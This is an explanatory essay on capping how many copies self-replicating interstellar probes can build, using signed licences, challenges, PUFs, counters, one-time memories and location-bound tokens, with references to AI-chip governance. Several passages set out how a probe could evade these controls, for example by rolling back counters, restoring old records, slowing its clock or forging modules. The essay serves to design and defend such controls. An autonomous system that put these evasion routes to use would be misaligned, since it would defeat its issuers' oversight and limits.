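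The parent's memory copy has to fit into this order too. Suppose a probe holds n single-build licences and passes its licences and its list to each offspring. If it copies its memory before marking the licence it has just used, the offspring inherits that licence unspent. The offspring can build with it and pass it on in the same way. The total number of builds T(n) would have to satisfy

T(n) = 1 + T(n − 1) + T(n)

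where T(n − 1) counts the parent's later builds and their descendants, and T(n) counts those of the offspring. No finite number satisfies this, so even one licence supports an endless lineage.

If the parent marks the licence first, the offspring's list shows it as spent and the endless lineage stops. But the other n − 1 licences are still unspent in both machines, which gives the total of 2ⁿ − 1 found earlier. To keep the total at n, the parent has to mark all its licences before it copies anything, either by spending them all or by entering the unspent ones as spent in the offspring's list. In the A-B-C example, A would include licence 3 in the lists it gives B and C but leave it off its own, so that only A could use it.

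| Order of steps | Builds from n licences | With three licences |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the memory, then mark the licence in use | No limit | No limit |
| Mark the licence in use, then copy the memory | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 |
| Mark every licence, then copy the memory | n | 3 |

These totals hold only if something enforces the order, which the holder has an incentive to break. The holder could save an image of the list before the marking and load it into the offspring afterwards. A signature from the parent's verifier would not reveal this, because the signature on an old list remains valid, as it does on an old licence.

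A challenge can solve this problem without a long wait. The new verifier sends a random number to its parent's verifier, which signs that number together with the current list. A list signed earlier cannot contain the new number. The two machines are side by side, so the exchange takes a fraction of a second. The new verifier must refuse all licences until the exchange is complete, and it needs a reliable way to recognise its parent's key.

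Even then, the rule covers only the licences that existed when the parent made the copy. If the issuer later signs and broadcasts licence 4, then A, B and C can all accept it, because none of their lists includes it.

### Asking the issuer every time

Petrie's 2024 design has a fallback for chips that have no secure memory to record used licences. Each time such a chip starts, it generates a request that includes random data. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, which signs it, and the chip can then run for a set number of operations. Petrie notes that this makes the system more complex but removes the need to trust a local record.

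If the probes at A, B and C used challenges, each would generate a different number. A licence signed for A's number would fail at B and C, and would fail at A if used a second time. This prevents repeat, parallel and inherited use, and the issuer can enforce an exact limit by counting the licences it signs. Even if each of the 282 billion probes in Ellery's 24 generations generated one 128-bit challenge, the chance of any two matching would be about one in 10¹⁶.

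Careless copying could still defeat the scheme. Many computers produce random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from a secret value. If the parent copies that value into its offspring, B and C will generate the same challenges, and one licence will work at both. A verifier therefore needs a physical source of randomness. Copying a stored challenge while the verifier waits for an answer would also let another verifier accept the same licence. A chip that expects a quick answer could keep its challenge in memory that is erased when the power goes off, but a probe may have to preserve its challenge for decades while preventing anyone from copying or restoring it.

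The main drawback is the round-trip delay. Suppose probes travel straight away from the issuer in the same 10-light-year, 100-year hops as before. A probe in generation k is 10 × k light-years from the issuer, so it waits 20 × k years for each licence. By the fifth generation, the wait is 100 years, as long as the flight. Over 24 generations, one round of waiting at each stop adds up to 6,000 years, compared with 2,400 years of flight. A probe could send its challenge at launch, and for the first five generations the reply would arrive by the end of the flight, but later generations would still have to wait.

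An issuer might accept the delay for the control it brings. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this arrangement a deadman's switch, because the machine stops unless permission keeps arriving. Petrie prefers it to an "off" signal, which may never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded location. Such a signal may never reach a probe either. But with a deadman's switch, an accident at the issuer's end can also stop all the machines. For chips, Petrie recommends backup copies of the signing keys, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices. Backup keys could work for probes too, but a replacement issuer at another star would have to receive them before the original failed.

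### The later design and its status

Petrie's 2025 design relies mainly on fresh challenges. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each generating its own 128-bit nonce and controlling some essential part of the chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy under 1 percent of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

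One variant builds the nonce from the block's unique ID and a count of the licences it has used, instead of a random number. The block stores the count in antifuses, which a chip can write once and never erase. About 2,000 antifuse bits would cover daily licences for five years. The nonce is unique but predictable, so an issuer that knew the block's ID could sign the next ten licences in advance, and each would still work only once and only at that block. Reuse is impossible as long as no two verifiers ever share a nonce. A verifier has to wait for the issuer only if the issuer cannot predict the nonce.

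Neither design appears to have reached commercial chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware-enforced licensing among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Intel did sell licences that unlocked extra features on its server processors, but TechSpot reports that the company archived the project's code in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. The Chip Security Act, still under negotiation in the US Congress in November 2026 according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), concerns the location of chips rather than their licensing. Researchers continue to build on the idea. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes signed licences that set a computing budget and an expiry date and that a chip could check without a network.

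### What an expiry date limits

An expiry date is one more signed field, and the verifier refuses the licence after that date. This lets the verifier delete old entries from its list, which would otherwise grow forever. It also discourages stockpiling, in which an owner saves up licences to use after the regulator has stopped issuing them.

An expiry date does not limit the number of copies. B and C can both present licence 3 on the same day, centuries before it expires. Similarly, the TLS standard warns that if a server checked only the age of a message, an attacker might replay it billions of times within the few seconds allowed.

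Suppose a probe has two single-build licences, every new verifier starts with an empty list, and each flight takes 100 years. Each probe builds two offspring as soon as it arrives and passes both licences on. If construction takes a negligible time and the licences expire after 1,000 years, ten generations can build before the deadline:

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 new probes

If licences expire after 2,000 years, the same two licences produce about 2.1 million probes. Expiry in less than 100 years would stop the process after the first two offspring, but every licence would then expire before a flight ended, and every probe would need a new one on arrival.

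Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, discuss building the limit into the machine itself, so that a replicator permanently loses the ability to copy itself after a certain date or a set number of copies. A copy counter needs no clock, and it directly limits the number of copies. But Freitas and Merkle note that a limit on generations, such as the one Ellery proposed, is not a complete safeguard unless there is also a limit on offspring per generation. A limit of two offspring per probe is not enough by itself either, because the population can keep growing if the generations never end.

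### Slow clocks and fast probes

Expiry dates depend on the verifier's clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists accurate timekeeping among the requirements for chips that enforce time-based rules. Ordinary inaccuracy would hardly matter to a probe, because a clock that loses a second a day is only about four days slow after 1,000 years. A clock that stops when the power fails is a bigger problem. If a probe lies dormant without power for a century, its clock restarts a century behind, and the probe will accept licences that expired in the meantime.

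A holder may also slow the clock on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an attacker might try this by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The issuer could broadcast signed messages giving the date, and a verifier that received one from the year 3000 would know the year was at least 3000. But a holder that controlled the antenna could block the messages.

Time dilation slows a clock even if nobody tampers with it. If a flight at speed v takes t years by the issuer's clock, a clock on the probe advances by only

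τ = t√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. The last column of the table shows how long a 100-year licence would last, by the issuer's clock, if the verifier travelled at that speed the whole time and made no correction.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | 10-light-year flight, issuer's clock | Same flight, probe's clock | Actual life of a 100-year licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 99.5 years | 100.5 years |
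| 50% | 20 years | 17.3 years | 115 years |
| 90% | 11.1 years | 4.8 years | 229 years |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 1.4 years | 709 years |

At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe's clock loses about six months per flight. If every new probe sets its clock by its parent's, the error reaches 12 years after 24 flights, and an issuer can allow for that by setting expiry dates 12 years earlier. At much higher speeds, the verifier has to correct its clock using the probe's speed, which is measured by instruments that the holder may control.

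## Licences bound to one machine's hardware

Petrie's device-ID check, which would tie licence 3 to the verifier at A, does not depend on a clock. But the verifier's hardware must have an identity that nobody can copy, or a holder could give the same identity to B and C. It must also keep a record of use that nobody can reset, or a holder could present licence 3 at A repeatedly.

Preventing reuse requires both identities that are hard to copy and records that are hard to reset. Each record covers only one machine, so even perfect records can't prevent parallel or inherited use if identities are easy to copy. Repeat use remains possible whenever a machine's record is easy to reset, even if its identity can't be copied.

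Trusted hardware is a component that designers assume will keep its keys secret and its state safe from copying, alteration and rollback, even by its owner. Defending against the owner is the hard part. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, while a chip that enforces rules must also be secure against its own user, who may attack it. A holder would be unusually well placed to do so, because it would have a factory at hand and no inspector within light-years.

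### Keys stored on a chip

The usual way to give a chip an identity is to store a secret key on it. *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) describes the standard test, in which the chip receives a random number and signs it with its key. A licence could include the digest of a chip's public key, and construction would start only if the chip could sign a new random number with the matching private key.

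A stored key is still data, so if a parent copies its whole memory into its offspring, the key is copied too and both machines pass the test. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key internally, because a key created elsewhere and loaded onto the chip may survive in another copy. This helps only if the parent's key never leaves its chip, so a design that doesn't store the key would be safer.

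### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a device whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between objects of the same design. In *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, Herder, Yu and colleagues mention an early version, a Cold War proposal for identifying nuclear weapons. Inspectors would spray a weapon with reflective particles, light it from several angles and record the pattern. They could repeat the measurement later to check that it was the same weapon, because nobody knew how to reproduce the arrangement of particles on another.

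Memory chips have a similar fingerprint. SRAM, a fast type of memory in most processors, stores each bit in a cell with two stable states. The design of the cell is symmetrical, but manufacturing always leaves one side slightly stronger, so most cells settle into the same state each time the power comes on. A chip can turn this into a key as follows:

1. **Manufacturing variation.** The factory makes the chip, and accidental differences between transistors fix each cell's preference for 0 or 1.
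2. **Challenge.** An input selects what to measure. SRAM has only one challenge, which is to switch it on. In another design, the arbiter PUF, two signals race through a circuit along paths set by the challenge, and the output bit shows which signal arrived first.
3. **Noisy response.** The chip reads the resulting bits. A few differ from the previous reading because of temperature, voltage, age or random noise.
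4. **Stable key.** Error correction removes the differences, and a hash function turns the corrected bits into a key. The key disappears when the chip loses power.

Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) suit the inheritance problem well because a parent can copy its complete design and memory into an offspring without passing on its identity. That identity depends on accidental physical differences that the design does not specify. Herder and colleagues note that even the original manufacturer could not make two identical PUFs without much finer control over its process.

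Measured error rates vary with the design. The figures below come from Herder and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor for Energy Harvesting* (2025). That paper describes a way to pick the most stable cells in advance.

| Design | What the researchers compared | Share of bits that differed |
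|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF on a radio tag | Readings of the same chip | About 10% |
| Arbiter PUF on a radio tag | Readings of different chips | About 50% |
| Off-the-shelf SRAM, 0 to 50 °C | Readings of the same chip | About 5% |
| Ring-oscillator PUF, which compares the speeds of identical circuits | Readings of the same chip | About 10% |
| SRAM, stable cells only | Readings of the same chip | 1% to 1.67% |

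These numbers are only roughly comparable because laboratories use different conditions and methods. Wachsmann (2012) pointed this out in *PUFs*, a talk about tests on 96 chips, and added that theoretical models of PUFs are often idealised.

An imperfect reading is enough to recognise a chip. With 256-bit responses like those of the radio tag, two readings of the same chip differ in about 26 bits, and readings of different chips differ in about 128. If the bits vary independently, a cutoff of 64 differing bits is about eight standard deviations from both averages, so rejecting the right chip or accepting a wrong one would be very rare.

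### Correcting the errors

A cryptographic key is useless if even one bit is wrong, so the chip has to remove every error. Suppose it must later recover the key bit 1 using five memory cells, which came up as 01101 when the chip was new. It repeats the key bit five times, giving 11111, and compares this with 01101, recording a 1 wherever they differ. The result, 10010, is called helper data, and the chip can store it openly.

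Years later one cell gives the wrong value, so the reading is 01001. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 11011. Most of these digits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

The method uses a lot of cells. Anyone who reads the helper data knows that the five cells first came up as either 01101 or 10010, so together they hide only one secret bit. The method also corrects too few errors for noisy chips. If each cell is wrong 15 percent of the time, the majority of five is wrong 2.7 percent of the time, and a 128-bit key would come out right in only about 3 percent of attempts.

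Practical designs use better codes. Herder and colleagues describe a design that reads 255 bits and corrects up to 30 errors, but its helper data reveals so much that at most 63 secret bits remain. Another design, by Roel Maes and colleagues, measures each cell's reliability beforehand. It extracts a 128-bit key from 1,536 cells with an average error rate of 15 percent, and fails about once in a million attempts.

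### Unlocking chips one at a time

Chip designers have a problem much like the issuer's. A designer who hires an outside factory has to give it the complete design, and the factory can then make extra chips and sell them itself. Integrated-circuit metering lets the designer control how many of the chips work. Hussain, Yellapantula and colleagues, in *BIST-PUF*, list metering among the uses of PUFs. One common approach works like this:

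1. The designer adds a lock to the chip's control circuits. The lock has an enormous number of possible starting states, and the chip works only after a sequence of inputs has moved it from its starting state to the working state.
2. When the factory first switches a chip on, its PUF response puts the lock in one of these states, effectively at random.
3. The factory reads the state and sends it to the designer.
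4. The designer, who alone knows how the states connect, works out the sequence for that chip and sends it back.
5. The chip stores the sequence and uses it at every start.

The same sequence fails on any other chip because that chip starts from a different state, so the designer can count the working chips by counting the sequences it has issued.

A replication issuer could meter verifiers in the same way, and the count would be exact. The response from the physical unclonable function (PUF) acts as a challenge that comes from manufacture instead of a random number generator, so the parent cannot accidentally copy it. But the report still has to reach the issuer and a reply has to come back, so the wait is as long as for any other challenge.

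### Naming a machine that does not exist yet

To avoid that wait, the issuer has to sign licences before launch. But a PUF has no identity until a factory makes it, and even the factory cannot choose that identity. A licence signed today therefore cannot name the verifier that a probe will build for its offspring at star B in 100 years. There are three ways around this ordering problem.

The licence can name the parent. The issuer builds the first probes at home, records their identities, and signs licences that only they can use. If it builds ten probes and allows each of them 99 builds, there can be at most 1,000 probes, including the first ten. Each parent counts its own builds, and the offspring's identities do not matter because the offspring have no licences.

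Binding a licence to one machine's hardware works without any messages, but it allows only one generation of builders. The parents must supply every other probe, and a probe sent to a star 1,000 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light must survive a 10,000-year trip without building a successor. For the offspring to build too, the parent's verifier must be able to license them and must have a rule for dividing its own allowance.

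**A local authority can enrol each offspring.** Once the parent has built a new verifier, a trusted station nearby measures its PUF and signs a certificate for its public key. The station must examine the physical chip, because a holder could otherwise generate thousands of keys in software and present each one as a new verifier.

If the station only certifies identities, the distant issuer still has to sign the licences, so the wait remains. If the station signs licences itself, it becomes a second issuer, and anyone who stole its key could authorise any number of probes. Every star where probes build would also need a station, which a probe would presumably have to build.

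The first probe can carry a stock of identity modules. The issuer makes them at home, switches each one on, records its public key and signs a licence that names that module. Each licence permits one build, but only where its module is present. To start construction, the verifier sends the module a fresh random number. The module burns its only fuse, signs the number, and never signs again. A probe at another star cannot use a copy of the licence because it does not have the module.

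Suppose a probe leaves with 1,022 modules. It uses two to build two offspring and gives each of them half of the remaining 1,020. Each offspring does the same with its 510. The stock runs out after nine generations, when there are 1,022 new probes. At one gram each, the modules would weigh about a kilogram in total. The 282 billion probes of Ellery's 24 generations would need 282,000 tonnes of modules, so the method suits an issuer that wants thousands of probes rather than enough to fill the Galaxy.

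| Approach | Who signs licences after launch | What limits the total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence names the parent | Nobody | The allowances of the original probes | Offspring cannot build |
| Local authority enrols offspring | The issuer or the local authority | Whatever the signer enforces | Either a long wait or a second issuer at every star |
| Stock of modules from home | Nobody | The number of modules | Lost modules, and holders that open or imitate one |

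Losses can only reduce the total. If one of the first two offspring fails in flight, its 510 modules are lost with it. An issuer could limit such losses by having each parent keep some modules back until it receives confirmation that its offspring have arrived.

### Records that cannot run backwards

The fuse in each module is the simplest record of use that a holder cannot easily reset. A verifier that will accept several licences can use a monotonic counter instead. Its value can only go up, and it survives a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could store the count in flash memory, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could round the count up each time it starts.

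Rounding a licence counter up is safe because an error loses permission to build instead of granting extra permission. A probe would need such measures less than an AI chip does, because it might accept a licence only once in decades and so can update the permanent record every time.

The counter must also stay with the identity it belongs to. Otherwise, an owner who cannot lower the counter might replace the part containing it with a new part whose counter reads zero. O'Gara and colleagues describe component pairing, in which parts check one another's identifiers and do not work in a new combination. An early optical PUF had the opposite problem. Its identity was the pattern laser light made after passing through a block of tiny glass spheres. According to Herder and colleagues, someone could detach the block from one processor and connect it to another, which would then pass as the first.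 Putting the PUF and the counter on the same piece of silicon avoids both problems.

### Why software cannot count its own runs

A counter in ordinary software offers no protection against reuse, because restoring an earlier copy of the software also restores the earlier count. If a program is meant to run only once, on any one input, the holder can save a copy of the program and its memory, run the original on input x, and then run the saved copy on input y. Encrypting or disguising the program does not help, since the holder can copy the file without understanding it. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) gives this as the reason that software alone cannot provide a one-time program, which a user can run on only one input.

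Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced one-time programs in 2008 and showed that a very simple piece of hardware makes them possible. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this device, called a one-time memory. It holds two strings, s₀ and s₁. When the user enters 0 or 1, the device outputs the matching string and destroys itself, without doing any other computing.

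To build a one-time program from such devices, the sender scrambles the program so that running it on an input requires a secret string for each bit of that input. Each bit has two possible strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and the sender loads each pair into its own one-time memory. A user with the input 101 reads the string for 1 from the first memory, the string for 0 from the second and the string for 1 from the third. The other three strings no longer exist, so the user cannot run the program on any other input.

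Because the user of a one-time program chooses the input after the sender has finished, such programs offer another way around the ordering problem in licensing. The issuer could hide its signing key in a one-time program that takes the digest of a new verifier's public key and returns a signed licence naming that verifier. A probe would build its offspring first, then use the program's single run on the digest of the new verifier's key. The issuer would never need to know the verifier's identity, and a copy of the licence would be useless to any other verifier.

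A 256-bit digest would require 256 one-time memories per licence. The probe can freely copy the scrambled program, which is data, but it has to carry the memories from home because they are physical objects. The offspring can build its own offspring only if the parent gives it more sets of memories.

Storing a licence in a one-time memory would prevent reuse only if the licence came out already tied to one machine, or if the verifier used up the device without revealing its contents. Otherwise, once the device released the licence, the holder could copy it like any ordinary file.

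Using a quantum computer instead does not remove the need for hardware. Almashaqbeh and Chatterjee (2023), in *Unclonable Cryptography*, note that the impossibility of copying quantum states does not by itself limit how often someone can run a program. Gupte and colleagues consider the classical devices a shaky foundation because security depends on how far the designer trusts the hardware to withstand a determined attacker.

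### Storing secrets in proteins

In *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Almashaqbeh, Canetti and colleagues propose a one-time memory without any electronics. Their consumable token is a vial of proteins, which the user destroys by reading them. Nobody knows how to copy a small sample of a protein whose sequence is unknown, and no known organism can do it either. DNA would not work, because laboratories can copy even a trace of it as often as they like.

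The sender makes a token in three steps:

1. It encodes the message as a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.
2. It attaches a second, shorter chain called a header, which a particular antibody recognises.
3. It mixes many copies of this protein with a much larger variety of decoys of similar length, mass and composition, each with a different header.

A recipient who knows the header can choose the matching antibody, use it to pull the right protein out of the mixture, and read the sequence with a mass spectrometer. The spectrometer breaks the protein into fragments, so reading the message uses up the sample. Without the antibody, a recipient can't separate the message from the decoys.

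The token contains only enough protein for an honest user to read it once. An attacker with a more sensitive instrument might need less protein per reading and so be able to read it several times. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore define an idealised token with v keys and v messages that an honest user can query once and an attacker up to n times. The right key also sometimes fails, and a similar but wrong key sometimes works.

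The simple one-time program would be insecure even at n = 2, because an attacker who could read each of the 256 tokens twice would obtain both strings from every token and could then run the program on any of 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Almashaqbeh and colleagues prevent this by using an error-correcting code to spread each input across several tokens and by scrambling the program in a stronger way. An attacker can then run the program on at most n inputs.

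If an issuer wants at most 1,000 builds and believes that no holder could manage more than five readings of each program, it can supply 200 such programs. Honest probes would then build 200 copies, and the worst attackers would build 1,000.

The chemistry is less certain than the mathematics, because Almashaqbeh and colleagues only conjecture that their laboratory procedure meets the definition and left the experiments for a later paper. A probe that can make proteins also raises a difficulty that a user on Earth might not. Once it has read a message, it has the sequence and can make a new vial with the same contents. This does no harm in a one-time program, where the strings already read work only for the inputs already used, but it would defeat any scheme that treated possession of the protein as permission.

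### A finite stock as a physical licence

A module or token from home is a licence in physical form. Others have proposed limiting replication by controlling physical supplies, usually raw materials. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben consider a self-replicating machine that would build infrastructure on the Moon. If each machine made two offspring, 13 generations would give about two million machines. Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection, two of which withhold materials.

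The first material is salt. The machine would need sodium and chlorine to process ore and to make magnets, silicone plastics and some sensors, but the Moon has little of either. Earth would supply the salt and could stop sending it. The second material is a mix of selenium and metals, including tungsten, nickel and cobalt, all of which would come from asteroid deposits near the Moon's south pole. Without these the machine could not make motors, cutting tools or the vacuum tubes in its electronics.

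Ellery and Eiben point out that the salt switch is specific to the Moon and would not work on Mars. The same reasoning counts against withholding materials from an interstellar probe. A probe that can mine a whole planetary system will probably find every stable element somewhere in it, and delivering salt from a parent star 10 light-years away would be impractical.

Identity modules, by contrast, are scarce because the probe cannot produce the issuer's signature on a new module's identity. It may have the materials and machinery to build a working module, but the verifier would reject it without that signature. This scarcity does not depend on what the probe finds at its destination or, unlike the scarcity of Marinko's imported chips, on what it can manufacture. The supply of signed modules also fixes the number of builds exactly, whereas a kilogram of tungsten might go into one probe or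 ten.

An advantage of withholding a material is that the supplier can change its mind. Earth can stop sending salt if lunar machines misbehave, whereas an issuer that has launched 1,022 modules cannot recall them.

Ellery and Eiben also discuss having one central factory build all the machines. This would provide firm control, but they consider it impractical because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication.

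### Opening or imitating a module

The obvious objection to hardware binding is that a probe could open any module or make a convincing imitation. A probe that can copy itself can build almost anything, and it may have centuries to work on the problem.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. O'Gara and colleagues report that the equipment for examining and altering chips is becoming cheaper, and that the techniques chip makers use to find faults also help attackers. A probe that makes its own chips would need similar techniques for quality control. Researchers have also defeated PUFs in the laboratory. Herder and colleagues describe software that used 640 responses from a simple arbiter PUF to predict the rest with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers read the start-up pattern of an SRAM chip and altered a second chip to match. PUFs are therefore hard to clone only while their responses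 stay secret.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection, and they fare differently on a probe:

- **Tamper-evident** hardware shows an inspector that someone has opened it. Without an inspector, this achieves nothing.
- **Tamper-resistant** hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. A probe with an asteroid belt and a few spare centuries may not be one of them.
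- **Tamper-respondent** hardware erases its keys when it detects an attack. Sensors that need power stop working when the battery dies, but a PUF can be part of the enclosure itself. The chip derives its key from the electrical properties of the intact case, so opening the case destroys the key even when the power is off.
- **Tamper-proof** hardware defeats every relevant attacker. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

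An attacker also benefits from having more time. AI chips have a working life of about three years, which O'Gara and colleagues see as a safeguard because each new generation can fix the weaknesses of the last. But a probe has to rely on the modules it left with. Carrying modules of several designs would help, since a method of opening one might not work on the others.

Goodell (2026) argues in *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* against relying on trusted hardware for offline digital cash, because a compromised device could spend the same tokens without limit. With a debit card, the bank's records cap the loss at the balance of one account. Nobody keeps such records between star systems, so a holder that extracted the key from even one module could imitate that module indefinitely and send the key to other probes by radio.

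But this objection is weaker than it seems, because licensing already assumes that the verifier controls the machinery. If it does, the holder needs the verifier's permission to make the tools for the attack. The weak point is maintenance, because a probe has to make spare parts and repair instruments for thousands of years without using up a licence each time, and the verifier has to tell a replacement microscope from one the holder wants for examining modules.

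Hardware binding therefore works best against probes that are not trying to defeat it. Inherited use can begin with a routine backup, and a PUF or a finite stock of modules completely prevents this kind of reuse, because copying a file does not copy the hardware. If a holder attacks the modules, they delay reuse for an unknown time. Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control over replicators can be worse than none because it creates an illusion of control, and an issuer that relied on modules alone would be taking that risk.

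### Keeping keys and counts for centuries

Even if nobody attacks a module, it must still work when a probe needs it. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) reports the longest test among these sources, which followed 16 small circuit boards for two years and collected about 175 million measurements. The number of bits that differed from the original reading rose by 19.3 percent. Earlier tests, which used high temperatures and voltages to speed up ageing, had suggested a larger rise.

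If errors kept increasing at the same rate, they would double in about ten years and reach nearly 11 times their original number in a century. A chip that started with 1.5 percent of its bits wrong would then have 16 percent wrong, slightly more than the average error rate in the design by Maes and colleagues. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because transistor ageing usually slows over time and a module spends most of a voyage switched off. But two years of data are weak evidence of how many errors a chip would have after 1,000 years.

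Designers can slow the drift. Herder and colleagues explain that a cell that holds a 0 for about ten days becomes more likely to start up as a 1, and a cell that holds a 1 should become more likely to start up as a 0. A chip could therefore store in each cell the opposite of its natural starting value, so that ageing strengthens the pattern. The chip could also power up every few years, recover its key while the errors are still correctable, and write new helper data to match the current reading. Helper data is not secret, so the probe can keep many copies.

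Counters are harder to preserve. Flash memory stores bits as electric charge, which slowly leaks away, and manufacturers typically guarantee that it will hold data for only ten or twenty years. Restoring a backup is the normal remedy for failing memory, but a rollback attack also works by restoring an old count. A verifier could instead keep several counters and trust the highest. Fuses should last longer because burning one changes the material, though a poorly burned fuse can sometimes reconnect.

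The designer can also choose whether a hardware failure cancels a licence or restores one. If a charged flash cell stands for an unspent licence and an empty cell for a spent one, leakage cancels licences and never restores them. The same is true of a protein token that decays in its vial or a PUF that drifts beyond correction. An issuer can launch extra modules to offset expected losses, but if fewer fail than expected, the surplus allows more probes than the issuer intended.

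## Licences valid at only one star

An issuer can name the star where a probe will build a verifier in 100 years, even though it cannot name the verifier itself. The conditions field of a licence could read "valid only at star B", and verifiers everywhere else would refuse that licence. Probes would not have to carry modules from home or wait for a distant issuer to reply.

The licence must name the star where the new probe is built. Naming only the probe's destination would not prevent reuse, because verifiers at A and C could both approve a probe bound for D.

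### Why a local record is enough

In the A-B-C example, suppose the issuer signs licences 1 and 2 for star A and licence 3 for star B. As before, the probes at A, B and C all hold licence 3.

1. The verifiers at A and C compare the star named in licence 3 with their own location and refuse it, whatever their lists show. Only a verifier at B can accept it.
2. One station at B keeps the record for the whole system. It checks licence 3 and marks it as spent in a single step, so it approves the licence at most once.
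3. Licences 1 and 2 work the same way at A. The three licences therefore allow at most three builds, however many copies exist.

The proof assumes that every verifier knows where it is, that the record at each star survives, and that the issuer never signs the same permission for a second star.

The earlier impossibility argument does not apply when each licence is valid at only one star, because it depends on verifiers at two stars being able to accept the same licence. The verifier at B can accept licence 3 without hearing from C, since the verifier at C would have refused it. Routine backups also become harmless. Even if a parent copies all its licences into every offspring, n single-build licences allow only n builds instead of 2ⁿ − 1.

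Verifiers within one system still have to agree, but they are close together. Light takes about 4 hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, a distance of about 30 astronomical units (au), where one au is the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, was 172 au away in November 2026 (Bailer-Jones, 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*), a distance light covers in about 24 hours. A mining station that remote would wait about two days for a reply from the station that keeps the record.

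### Electronic scrip for a single shop

Designers of electronic payments used the same idea in the 1990s. Glassman, Manasse and colleagues, in *The Millicent Protocol for Inexpensive Electronic Commerce*, wanted to support purchases of less than a cent, which are too small to justify a message to a bank. Their customers buy scrip, a form of digital cash that only one vendor accepts. The vendor checks it in two steps:

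1. It combines the scrip's contents with a secret, computes the digest and compares the result with the one on the scrip. A mismatch means that someone has altered or forged the scrip.
2. It looks up the scrip's ID number in its own list of spent scrip.

An early version handled about 1,000 requests per second on one computer. Glassman and colleagues also used scrip, with no money involved, to control access to services behind a network firewall. A replication licence does something similar.

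Millicent's vendors check scrip with the same secret they use to make it. This is safe because a vendor that forged its own scrip would only cheat itself. A probe's verifier should contain only the issuer's public key, because a holder that extracted the secret used to make licences could forge its own. A star's record needs only one entry for each licence that names the star, so it can stay short without the expiry dates that vendors put on scrip.

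A customer who wants to spend scrip at a different vendor needs a broker to exchange it. Poutanen, Hinton and Stumm (1998) point out in *NetCents* that if customers rarely return to the same vendor, the broker has to take part in every transaction. A probe that needs to change its destination has a similar problem.

### Kent's fixed-path tokens

With a one-star licence, the issuer chooses the place before launch. Kent describes a token whose holder chooses the next place at each stop and tells the bank's local agent. For a probe that starts at A, the scheme would work as follows:

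1. The holder receives the token at A and tells the issuer's agent there where it wants the token to be valid next, for example at B.
2. The agent at A sends a confirmation to the agent at B. Without it, the agent at B will not accept the token.
3. At B, the holder either spends the token or names another star, D. If it names D, the agent at B sends D its own confirmation and states that it received one from A.
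4. The agent at the last star checks the token and the chain of confirmations back to A before accepting it.

Two stars cannot both have a complete chain, because each agent lets the token move to only one next star. The holder does not have to wait, because the confirmation arrives before the probe. If B is 10 light-years from A, the confirmation takes 10 years and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100, which leaves 90 years to resend the confirmation if it gets lost.

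Kent considers it a drawback that the issuer learns in advance where the holder will spend the token. Jiang, Kent and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage* that announcing the place in advance prevents forgery and allows instant checking, but sacrifices the user's privacy. They used quantum signals to restore that privacy for uses such as financial trading. An issuer of replication licences would probably prefer to know where its probes are going, so it could use ordinary data instead of quantum signals.

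### The general rule for S-money

Fixed-path tokens are a special case of what Kent calls S-money. The holder's agents make statements at various points about where the token should be valid, and the issuer's agents pass these on to every point a signal can reach. A token is valid at a point Q if the statements that have reached Q establish two facts:

- The token's rules allow it to be valid at Q.
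- The token cannot be valid at any point that is spacelike separated from Q.

As before, an agent that accepts the token warns the others.

Under this rule, reports from several stars together determine the destination. In an example adapted from Kent, stations at A, B and C each broadcast how much accessible metal they have found, and the licence is valid only where the figure is highest. Once all the reports have arrived, each verifier compares the same three numbers and reaches the same answer. If the highest figure is tied, the licence is valid nowhere. If C's report never reaches B, the verifier at B has to refuse, because C's figure might match or exceed B's. In a cluster 20 light-years across, the reports take at most 20 years to arrive, and probes can be in flight during that time.

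*Flexible quantum tokens in spacetime* (Kent and Pitalúa-García, 2020) describes a scheme that lets the holder choose later where to use the licence, as long as news of the choice can still arrive in time at every place where it might be used. Suppose A, B and C are all 10 light-years apart, and a probe leaves A for B on a 100-year flight. If the licence might be used at either B or C in year 100, the probe can wait until about year 90 to choose.

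Kent assumes that the issuer's agents are completely trustworthy, have secure links to one another, and store every statement for as long as it might matter. In a probe fleet, the agents would be verifiers. A star that no probe has visited has no agent, so the verifier must arrive with the holder. Kent's scheme can work with moving agents if they wait for the relevant messages before accepting a token, and a probe could carry the confirmation from its last stop.

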